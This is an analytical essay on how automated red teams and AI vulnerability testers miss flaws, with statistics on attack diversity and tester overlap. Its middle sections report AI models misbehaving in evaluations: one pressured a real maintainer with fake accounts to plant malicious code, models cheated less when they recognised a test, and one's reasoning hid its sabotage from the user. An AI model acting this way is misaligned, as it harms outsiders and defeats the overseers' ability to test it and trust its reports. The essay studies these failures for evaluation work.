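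To measure variety, Tava used a program that turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two lists is close to zero when the texts are nearly alike. Suppose an untrained attacker writes three attacks for one request, and the distances between the three pairs are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. After training, the distances are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. The averages are

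(0.20 + 0.22 + 0.24) / 3 = 0.22

(0.10 + 0.14 + 0.18) / 3 = 0.14

and the attacker has kept 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64 of its original spread. These distances are invented, but the averages are close to those in Tava's first run, which fell from 0.221 to 0.143. The real calculation used eight attacks per request and 25 requests.

The table gives the remaining spread. The attacker's success rate, in brackets, is the share of 26 test requests on which its first attack got past the original, untrained defender.

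| Stage | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) |
| After 4 rounds | 1.08 (42%) | 0.84 (4%) | 0.79 (35%) |
| After 8 rounds | 0.67 (92%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.79 (58%) |
| After 12 rounds | 0.63 (85%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

Over the whole experiment, the attacks' success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points while their spread fell by nearly 40%. Anyone who watched only the success rate would have seen the attacker improving. A short trial could also have been misleading, because the spread rose at first in two of the runs, once to 1.66 times its starting value.

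Whether the narrowing matters depends on the purpose of the test. By the end, the attacker needed at most eight tries to get past the original defender on any of the 26 requests, so it was still very good at showing that each request could succeed. It would be less useful for counting the separate weaknesses a developer has to fix. For that purpose, 20 successful attacks through ten different weaknesses are more useful than 80 through the same one.

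Some of the measured loss of spread came from attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tend to score as more similar, and in two runs the attacks about doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the remaining spread was 0.68 to 0.72, a loss of about 30%.

The average also hides differences between the runs. An automated classifier sorted the successful attacks into seven families of tactics. The largest family accounted for 79% of the successes at the end of the first run but only 32% in the third, although the two runs had lost almost the same amount of spread. A developer who wants to know which tactics an attacker has abandoned needs both the spread and the breakdown by family, and preferably a person to check the families, which Tava did not have.

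Tava ended the training early, partly because of the budget and after seeing interim results. Stopping this way can make the narrowing look more certain than it is. All three runs used the same test requests. None of them included a reward for variety, so the experiment can't show whether OpenAI's remedy would have prevented the loss.

### Variety by design

Later systems have tried other ways to keep attacks varied. Wei and colleagues report that their rule about varied prompts stopped the search from settling on a few templates, and that the search continued to find new problems after other automated methods had levelled off.

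In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started instead with 1,000 prompts that people had written to make image generators produce unsafe pictures, and seven strategies drawn from those people's explanations. Four language models then wrote variations, and the researchers kept the most dissimilar ones. The final 27,650 prompts succeeded about as often as the originals.

The number of places mentioned in the prompts rose from 58 to 535. That partly reflects the size of the new set, and one of the seven strategies was to change the place, so an increase was almost certain. A better measure is entropy, which takes into account how evenly the prompts are spread among places. It rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, which is like going from

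2^5.28 ≈ 39

equally common places to

2^7.48 ≈ 179

The new prompts were clearly more varied in this respect, but they still belonged to the same four categories of harm as the originals: bias, hate, sexual content and violence.

### Harms that nobody listed

Quaye and colleagues describe an image generator that drew only Muslims when given the prompt "Friday prayers", although other faiths also hold Friday services. The user did not attack the model or ask for anything harmful. To recognise the picture as a stereotype, a tester has to know about those other services and consider it harmful to leave them out. A nudity classifier, like one of those that scored the researchers' images, would not flag it.

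In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that such omissions are systematic. Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers beat people on standard benchmarks, citing Mulla and colleagues among other evidence. But a benchmark measures how well an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, so it can't show whether the list is complete.

The argument's premise is that a list of harms reflects the people who wrote it. According to Gaikwad, the standard lists are in English and assume American or British law and Western institutions. This is plausible, but it would matter little if tests based on those lists also exposed harms elsewhere.

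Gaikwad's next premise is that they rarely do. In one study Gaikwad cites, an automated method called MM-ART found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn conversations in other languages than in single English questions. That comparison changes both the language and the length, and safeguards also weaken over long conversations in English. Another study, UbuntuGuard, used queries written by 155 African specialists and found that English-centred benchmarks overstate models' safety in other languages. A third, STAR, found that evaluators catch the kinds of failure they have learned to expect from their own background.

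An experiment with 118 people in India and the United States points to a harm that the lists omit. AI writing suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western styles and helped the Americans more. Each suggestion may have been polite and harmless on its own, so a red team looking for dangerous answers might have found nothing to report.

The last premise is that automation cannot close the gap, because rephrasing a request in thousands of ways does not reveal that a category is missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this to the history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of their systems. A 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered that they could recover secret keys by timing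 a computation or causing hardware errors.

Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are another example. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Both cases show that a careful test can overlook whole groups of people or kinds of attack. But human experts made these omissions, so the cases are weak evidence that automation is especially bad at noticing what a test leaves out. They are stronger evidence for including outsiders than for preferring people to programs.

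### Could developers add the missing harms later?

A developer could object that the list doesn't have to be complete at the start, because people can report new kinds of harm as users run into them, and the developer can add these to the next test. Gaikwad agrees that this helps. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using other languages, and when Gaikwad later tested a different model, it failed far less often.

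Gaikwad replies that reports are also uneven. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so developers may never learn of harms to people whom those outlets rarely cover. Faster updates would then improve protection mainly where reporting is already good.

The UK's AISI built an automated test from an accidental discovery. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was taking one of AISI's hacking tests when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. AISI's researchers then created 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident and found similar behaviour in several other models. Automation helped them learn how widespread the problem was, but they knew what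 to look for only after the accident. The accident also happened in front of people whose job was to study it, which is rarely true of harms to ordinary users.

Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker with an English-centred list finds harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
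- Incident reports bring in harms from other languages as quickly as those in English.

The first would be the most informative because it would directly compare people and programs on harms outside the list. Gaikwad's experiment addresses only the second.

### The same requests in six languages

Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and used another AI model to label each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out 25 requests about copyrighted text because they measured the model's ability rather than its safety, since it could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

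None of the 75 remaining requests produced an unsafe answer in English. In the other languages, 35 of 375 did (9.3%), with five to eight in each language. A group of 25 requests that include some background text produced 24 of the 35 unsafe answers, although it made up only a third of the requests.

If English and the other languages were equally safe, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 770 tries. That figure treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are 75 requests translated five times, so the true odds are less extreme. Zero failures in 75 prompts is compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 4%. The evidence for a difference is still fairly good, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

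Part of the gap between languages may come from bad translations or labelling errors. For example, no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the highest Yoruba rate. Gaikwad presents the experiment only as proof that a gap exists. The experiment uses an existing list of harms, so it can show that the safeguards work less well in some languages, but not that the list is missing a harm.

The experiment also qualifies Gaikwad's last premise. Once someone had decided to test other languages, programs did the translating, questioning and scoring in about two hours on a single computer. MM-ART is automated too. Programs can evidently find failures outside the English tests when a person chooses where to search, but it is still unclear whether they can make that choice themselves.

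### Giving an attacker new goals

The scoring program often determines which harms an automated red team looks for. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that most automated red teams rely on content-safety classifiers, which detect harms such as offensive language and criminal advice. Few of these classifiers have been trained to recognise an AI agent that leaks private data or writes malicious software. An attacker trained on such a classifier may even learn to produce only profanity, because the classifier counts that as success.

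Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an attacker that takes its goal as a plain-language instruction. For each goal, another language model writes examples and a rubric for judging success. Training on one set of goals also made the attacker better at goals it had never practised. The researchers measured success on these new goals with separate detection programs instead of the rubrics, so the attacker had not simply learned to satisfy one judge.

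This solves part of the problem Gaikwad describes. Someone who thinks of a new harm can test for it without first building a classifier and training a new attacker. But a person still had to name the goals, including those held back from training.

A language model can also suggest goals. Beutel and colleagues gave one a few examples and asked for 200 more. A longer list might well include harms that the developers had not considered, but if the model was trained mostly on English text, it may omit the same harms the developers did. Researchers could check this by comparing its suggestions with harms that people in other countries have reported. This comparison is close to the first finding on Gaikwad's list.

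### Models that recognise a test

A red team that lists the right harm and tries varied attacks can still get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. AISI had this problem with its 100 scenarios. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor, to give eight models a simulated hacking exercise with clear limits. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it held back, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

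| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
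| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored 0%, but neither score is strong evidence of safety. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might go ahead with an easier one. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but it and the other recent Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

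Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 came from better training and how much from models recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. But the researchers advise against dismissing misbehaviour for this reason. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while writing that they were simulated.

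### A single added sentence

AISI only observed which models suspected a test, so it could not measure how much the suspicion changed their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) describes a small experiment in which two Anthropic models attempted a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The experiment varied only whether the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring behaviour.

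| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence made little difference to the older model but prevented most of the newer one's cheating. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the sentence, in which case its rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

Across all of the author's similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have weak scoring, so its low rate in the traps may be a poor guide to its behaviour in less recognisable situations. The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task.

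### Good answers and bad actions

A test can give a misleadingly good result even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

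After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued working, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm, although for some of them the result depended on the wording of the question.

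An automated red team that describes a situation and scores the model's opinion of it would have missed this failure, however many questions it asked. Finding it requires having the model do the task. Scoring the model's actions can also be difficult, because the model's account of its work may be false. In a previous AISI study, some models continued sabotage that had begun earlier in the record of their work. In 65% of such cases, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match what it presented to the user, compared with 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A judge that read only the model's messages to the user could easily have scored the work as harmless.

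### Making tests harder to recognise

Researchers can make a test look more like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. That was in April 2026, before the newer models that recognise tests more often came out, so the same set-up might not work on them.

Realism may also conflict with the search for successful attacks. Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to write prompts like a real user's, and the target model may recognise a strange prompt as a test more easily. AISI says a key next step is developing methods that search hard for failures while keeping the scenario realistic. It also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's current method might not catch this.

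## What relying on a single tester hides

A developer whose tester finds nothing usually wants to conclude that little is left to find. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. The tester finds most flaws of the kinds it looks for.
2. This run was typical of what the tester can do.
3. Few of the program's flaws are of kinds that the tester can't find.

Public tests give reasons to doubt each of them.

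### How much a clean result rules out

Even the best AI models can miss most of the known flaws in a program. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* scores models on 231 known flaws in a codebase that it keeps secret so that no model can train on the answers. The best run found 30.7% of the flaws, and 20 of the 25 runs found less than 20%.

Suppose a tester has a 30.7% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. The chance that it finds nothing in a program with five flaws is

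(1 − 0.307)⁵ ≈ 0.16

or 16%. The table compares it with an imaginary tester that finds 80% of flaws.

| Flaws in the program | Chance of a clean result, 30.7% tester | Chance of a clean result, 80% tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.6% | Almost zero |

A clean result from either tester is good evidence that the program doesn't have dozens of flaws, but much weaker evidence that it has none, and an attacker may need only one.

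These figures are also too optimistic, because a tester often misses several flaws for the same reason. If all ten flaws break business rules and the tester watches only for crashes, it will miss all ten every time.

Checking whether a run was typical is easier. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most of the models, the three runs together found substantially more vulnerabilities than a single run did. A model may start in one part of the code and miss a bug, then start somewhere else the next time and find it. A developer who has run an AI agent only once can therefore learn a lot by running it again.

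The third assumption is the hardest to check, because success on one flaw is weak evidence of success on the next. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3 32B did well on a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD but declared vulnerable OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Another open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, essentially proposed the real fix for the same OpenBSD flaw.

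In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the security company Vidoc tested two stronger models on the OpenBSD flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none of its three. Two equally good models would split this unevenly about one time in ten, so the difference may be luck, but a developer using only GPT-5.4 would have seen three clean results.

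Developers also can't avoid the problem by choosing the best model. *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (The News International, 2026) describes a comparison of 11 models on code for Android, connected devices and blockchains, in which none was reliably ahead.

A nearly clean result can also be hard to interpret when the tester is known to be strong. Claude Mythos Preview found only one low-severity bug in curl. Sceptics took this as evidence that the model was overrated, but it could equally mean that curl has few bugs left. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, written by a penetration tester, calls the result real but not decisive, since the makers of Firefox reported the opposite. The long list of Firefox bugs makes it less likely that the curl result is due to a weak tester, but it doesn't show that the model is equally good at finding the kinds of bug that curl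 has.

### A fuzzer and an AI agent on Chrome's JavaScript engine

The most direct way to find what one tester misses is to run a different one on the same code. Groß's comparison of two testers on V8 is unusually informative because both run there every day. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, generates JavaScript programs continuously and usually picks up a change to V8 within hours. BigSleep, an AI agent, runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

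Groß's totals of 45 vulnerabilities for BigSleep and 37 for Fuzzilli leave out probable duplicate reports. On 11 May 2026, for instance, Google's bug-filing system opened a report on a crash that Fuzzilli had found, and closed it the same day because the crash no longer happened. Developers had most likely just fixed the same bug under another report, which the system had failed to match because the two crashes looked slightly different.

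The next table applies the two overlap figures, 25% from the bug records and about 60% from separate experiments, to those totals. It treats overlap as the percentage of all distinct bugs found that were shared.

| | 25% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 16 | 31 |
| Found only by BigSleep | 29 | 14 |
| Found only by Fuzzilli | 21 | 6 |
| Different bugs in total | 66 | 51 |

Google would have missed 21 of 66 bugs (32%) or 6 of 51 (12%) with BigSleep alone, and 44% or 27% with Fuzzilli alone. The second figure in each pair is only an illustration, because the 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities.

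For a developer choosing one tester, the higher overlap figure is probably the better guide, because without Fuzzilli, a bug that it found first would still be there for BigSleep to find. But a tester that can find a bug in an experiment may not find it in daily use. Under either figure, each tester found vulnerabilities that the other did not.

BigSleep also reported many faults in how V8 was configured, which Groß left out because they had little effect on security. One was a gap in the mechanism that blocks unsafe settings. A fuzzer that detects bugs by looking for crashes is unlikely to report a fault like that.

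AI-found vulnerabilities may differ in severity too. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they more often let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. This could reflect what AI is good at finding or where people choose to use it.

### Three AI models on the same code

In November 2026, the security company Echo reported almost no agreement among three AI models on the flaws they found, even though two AI models differ less than a fuzzer and an AI agent do. Echo sells a product that runs several models, so it benefits from this conclusion.

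Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), names the models as Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each examined the same three open-source projects with the same supporting software, and together they raised 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker could not reach, leaving 121 possible issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

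Only Mythos found a flaw that lets 512 bytes of bad input shut down a web service. An Echo researcher quoted in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) says the other two models missed it because GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

But each model ran only once on each project, and luck alone could produce numbers like Echo's. Suppose the projects contain 287 issues, and someone runs a single model three times, with a 1 in 6 chance of finding each issue in each run. The expected number of issues found in exactly one run is

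287 × 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)² ≈ 100

The number found in exactly two is

287 × 3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) ≈ 20

and the number found in all three is

287 × (1/6)³ ≈ 1

The calculation shows that Echo's totals can't establish a difference between the three models, though it doesn't prove that the models are interchangeable. To find out, Echo would have to run each model several times and check whether two runs of the same model agree more than runs of two different models.

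Some other evidence suggests that the differences are real. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared four models on two codebases and found that they tended to catch different classes of vulnerability. For example, Claude was good at reasoning about a program's overall structure, and GLM-5 was good at tracing data through it. If such strengths persist over repeated runs, a second model could catch vulnerabilities that rerunning the first would not.

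A second model can be worth running even if the differences are mostly luck. Echo's runs cost about $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.3 still found confirmed issues that Mythos had missed. Someone who has already paid for one Mythos run could try both other models for about a sixth of the price of another Mythos run.

### Estimating the flaws that neither tester found

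The overlap between two testers can also help to estimate how many flaws both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If a second catch of 50 includes 10 marked fish, about a fifth of the fish in the lake have marks, so the lake holds about 500. In general,

total ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number in both

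For V8, BigSleep's 45 vulnerabilities are the first catch and Fuzzilli's 37 the second. With 16 shared, the estimate is

45 × 37 / 16 ≈ 104

and with 31 shared, it is

45 × 37 / 31 ≈ 54

The testers found 66 different vulnerabilities in the first case and 51 in the second. About 38 would therefore remain undiscovered in the first case and only three in the second, though each tester found the same number in both cases.

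The estimate depends just as much on which total the 25% overlap is measured against. If it meant a quarter of Fuzzilli's 37, the testers would share only about nine, and the estimate would rise to 185. Both testers look for bugs in newly added code, so these totals cover recent changes to V8 but not bugs in its older code.

The formula assumes that the second catch is independent of the first and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Bugs break these assumptions in several ways. If developers fix a bug after one tester reports it, the other tester can no longer find it, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate is also too high when nobody notices that two reports describe the same bug.

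Differences in difficulty usually push the estimate the other way. Imagine 100 easy flaws that each of two testers finds half the time, and 100 hard ones that each finds a tenth of the time. On average, each tester finds 60 flaws, and they share 25 easy ones and 1 hard one. The formula gives

60 × 60 / 26 ≈ 138

although there are 200. If the testers could not find the hard flaws at all, each would find 50 and they would share 25, so the estimate would be

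50 × 50 / 25 = 100

The estimate exactly matches the number of easy flaws. It omits the other 100, and nothing in the two testers' results shows that they exist. Capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws the testers miss by chance, but not how many they both miss systematically.

False alarms also inflate the estimate. Two models are less likely to invent the same bug than to find the same real one, so most false alarms look like flaws that only one tester could find. The capture-recapture estimate for Echo's models was 287, but it would fall to about 170 if 30 of the 100 issues found by only one model were false. Echo's list still contained some false alarms, because 13 of the 55 issues that the models rated as severe did not work at all when Echo tried to exploit them.

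### Why different testers miss the same flaws

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. If each version failed at different times, a majority vote would nearly always be right. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

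The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Based on the others' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately, but some inputs were hard for everybody, and the students tended to make mistakes on the same ones.

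The experiment concerned programs, not testers, but a flaw can be hard for testers to find for the same reason that an input is hard for programs to handle. Yang and colleagues' six agent systems are a more direct example, because they kept finding the same AnonVul flaws and missing the same others.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great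 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Both studies relied mainly on questions with fixed answers, and giving the same wrong answer differs somewhat from overlooking the same bug. Still, their results are a reason not to treat two leading models as independent testers. As models improve, each will miss fewer flaws, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those the first one misses.

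Shared errors also make agreement between models less reassuring. All three of Echo's models initially flagged the same eight findings, but Echo's filtering removed seven of them. The security company Cecuro had five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, review code from three public auditing contests. They produced 93 findings, none of which was a real vulnerability. All five agents confirmed the top-ranked finding with high confidence, and it survived four rounds of automated review. When a person pointed out an arithmetic mistake, the model immediately agreed that the finding was wrong. This account comes from a company press release, but it shows that agreement among agents is weak evidence when they all run on the same model.

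Echo's own checking has a related weakness. GLM-5.3 wrote the attacks that Echo used to test every model's findings, which made the scores consistent but didn't ensure they were correct. If GLM-5.3 couldn't exploit a real flaw that Mythos had found, Echo would have marked the flaw as false or less serious. Echo calls GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit.

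Testers are less likely to share a blind spot if they work in different ways. A fuzzer and an AI agent choose inputs very differently, and Anthropic's no-crash proofs don't rely on choosing inputs. But if all three use the same harness, they will miss any fault in code it never calls, and if they look only for crashes, they will miss a wrong refund. Before adding a tester, a developer should therefore check whether it shares the old one's way of choosing inputs, its harness, or its definition of a failure.

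### The pesticide paradox

Running one tester for years makes its blind spots matter more. Beizer (1990) called this the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques*. Every method of finding bugs leaves behind some subtler ones it can't catch, much as a pesticide leaves the insects that survive it.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A tester can't find 20 of them and has a 50% chance of finding each of the other 80 in any run. Developers fix whatever it finds before the next run.

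| Run | Flaws found | Flaws left | Share of those left that the tester can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 80% |

Removing 75 flaws has improved the program a great deal. But because the tester finds fewer and fewer flaws, the program looks almost free of them, even though a quarter of the original flaws remain and this tester cannot find most of those. An automated attacker that settles on a few tactics makes this worse, because it gradually stops finding some flaws it could once find.

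Changing only part of a tester can be enough to find flaws it missed. Google (2024) used a language model to write new harnesses for projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for years. The new harnesses led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, and Google concluded that even well-fuzzed code still needs new kinds of harness. Project Zero (2024) reports that, around the same time, BigSleep found a vulnerability in SQLite that both OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed.

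The paradox also makes new testers look better than old ones, as it did with the AI system that searched Firefox. If AI agents had been searching open-source code since 2016 and someone had invented fuzzing in 2026, the fuzzers would probably have found an impressive number of bugs that AI had missed for a decade. V8 is a fairer comparison because both testers test the same new code.

### Paying for a second tester

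Adding a different kind of tester can help far more than giving the old one more computing power. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, a system that combines AI agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. On 54 known vulnerabilities, Jazzer alone exploited 8, while Gondar's best version exploited 41 at a similar or lower cost. A version using a small, cheap model exploited 27 for $182 in total. The team built Gondar and knew which flaws it was meant to reach, so the gain on unknown flaws may be smaller.

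Claims that a second tester would have caught a particular flaw deserve more suspicion. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports testing whether several models could find a published flaw. None found it at first, and none found it reliably even when shown the one function that contained it. Models can find it reliably when given a precise description of how it works, but someone who could write that description would not need the tester. Semgrep adds that finding a known flaw means little without a count of the false alarms that came with it.

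Someone has to check those reports, which usually costs more than producing them. All of Echo's runs cost about $355. Having an expert spend an hour on each of the 121 issues would cost $12,100 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour.

The V8 figures give a rough idea of the work involved. BigSleep filed 441 reports in six months. If 29 of its vulnerabilities were ones that Fuzzilli had not found, adding BigSleep to Fuzzilli meant

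441 / 29 ≈ 15

reports for each extra vulnerability. With only 14 such vulnerabilities, it meant about 32. Adding Fuzzilli to BigSleep would have meant 15 or 53 reports for each. Many of the other reports were real bugs with little effect on security, so the effort was not all wasted, and software closed some duplicates without anyone's help. Groß considers it too early to compare the two on cost per bug, because nobody has tuned either system for that, but recommends that software companies use both.

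Few projects have as many staff as Google to review reported flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% to be real, and developers had released 97 fixes. At an hour each, reviewing the remaining 21,119 would take one person more than ten years of full-time work, so a second tester would mostly have added to these projects' backlog.

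Too many bad reports can also crowd out good ones. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports to the programme that pays people for finding flaws in its open-source software. According to *L'IA a tué (pour l'instant) l'un des programmes de sécurité de Google* (Baba Aissa, 2026), automated submissions had overwhelmed the programme, and almost none described a real flaw. The pause also shut out people who had found real flaws.

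A second tester's reports are easiest to check when each one includes a crash that anyone can reproduce. But a team that already runs a fuzzer has probably found many of its program's crashes, and most of the flaws it is missing may be broken rules, which take an expert's time to confirm. If the team can check only ten more reports a month, it may do better to have an AI agent examine the few parts of the program where a broken rule would do the most harm than to scan everything and leave most of the reports unread.
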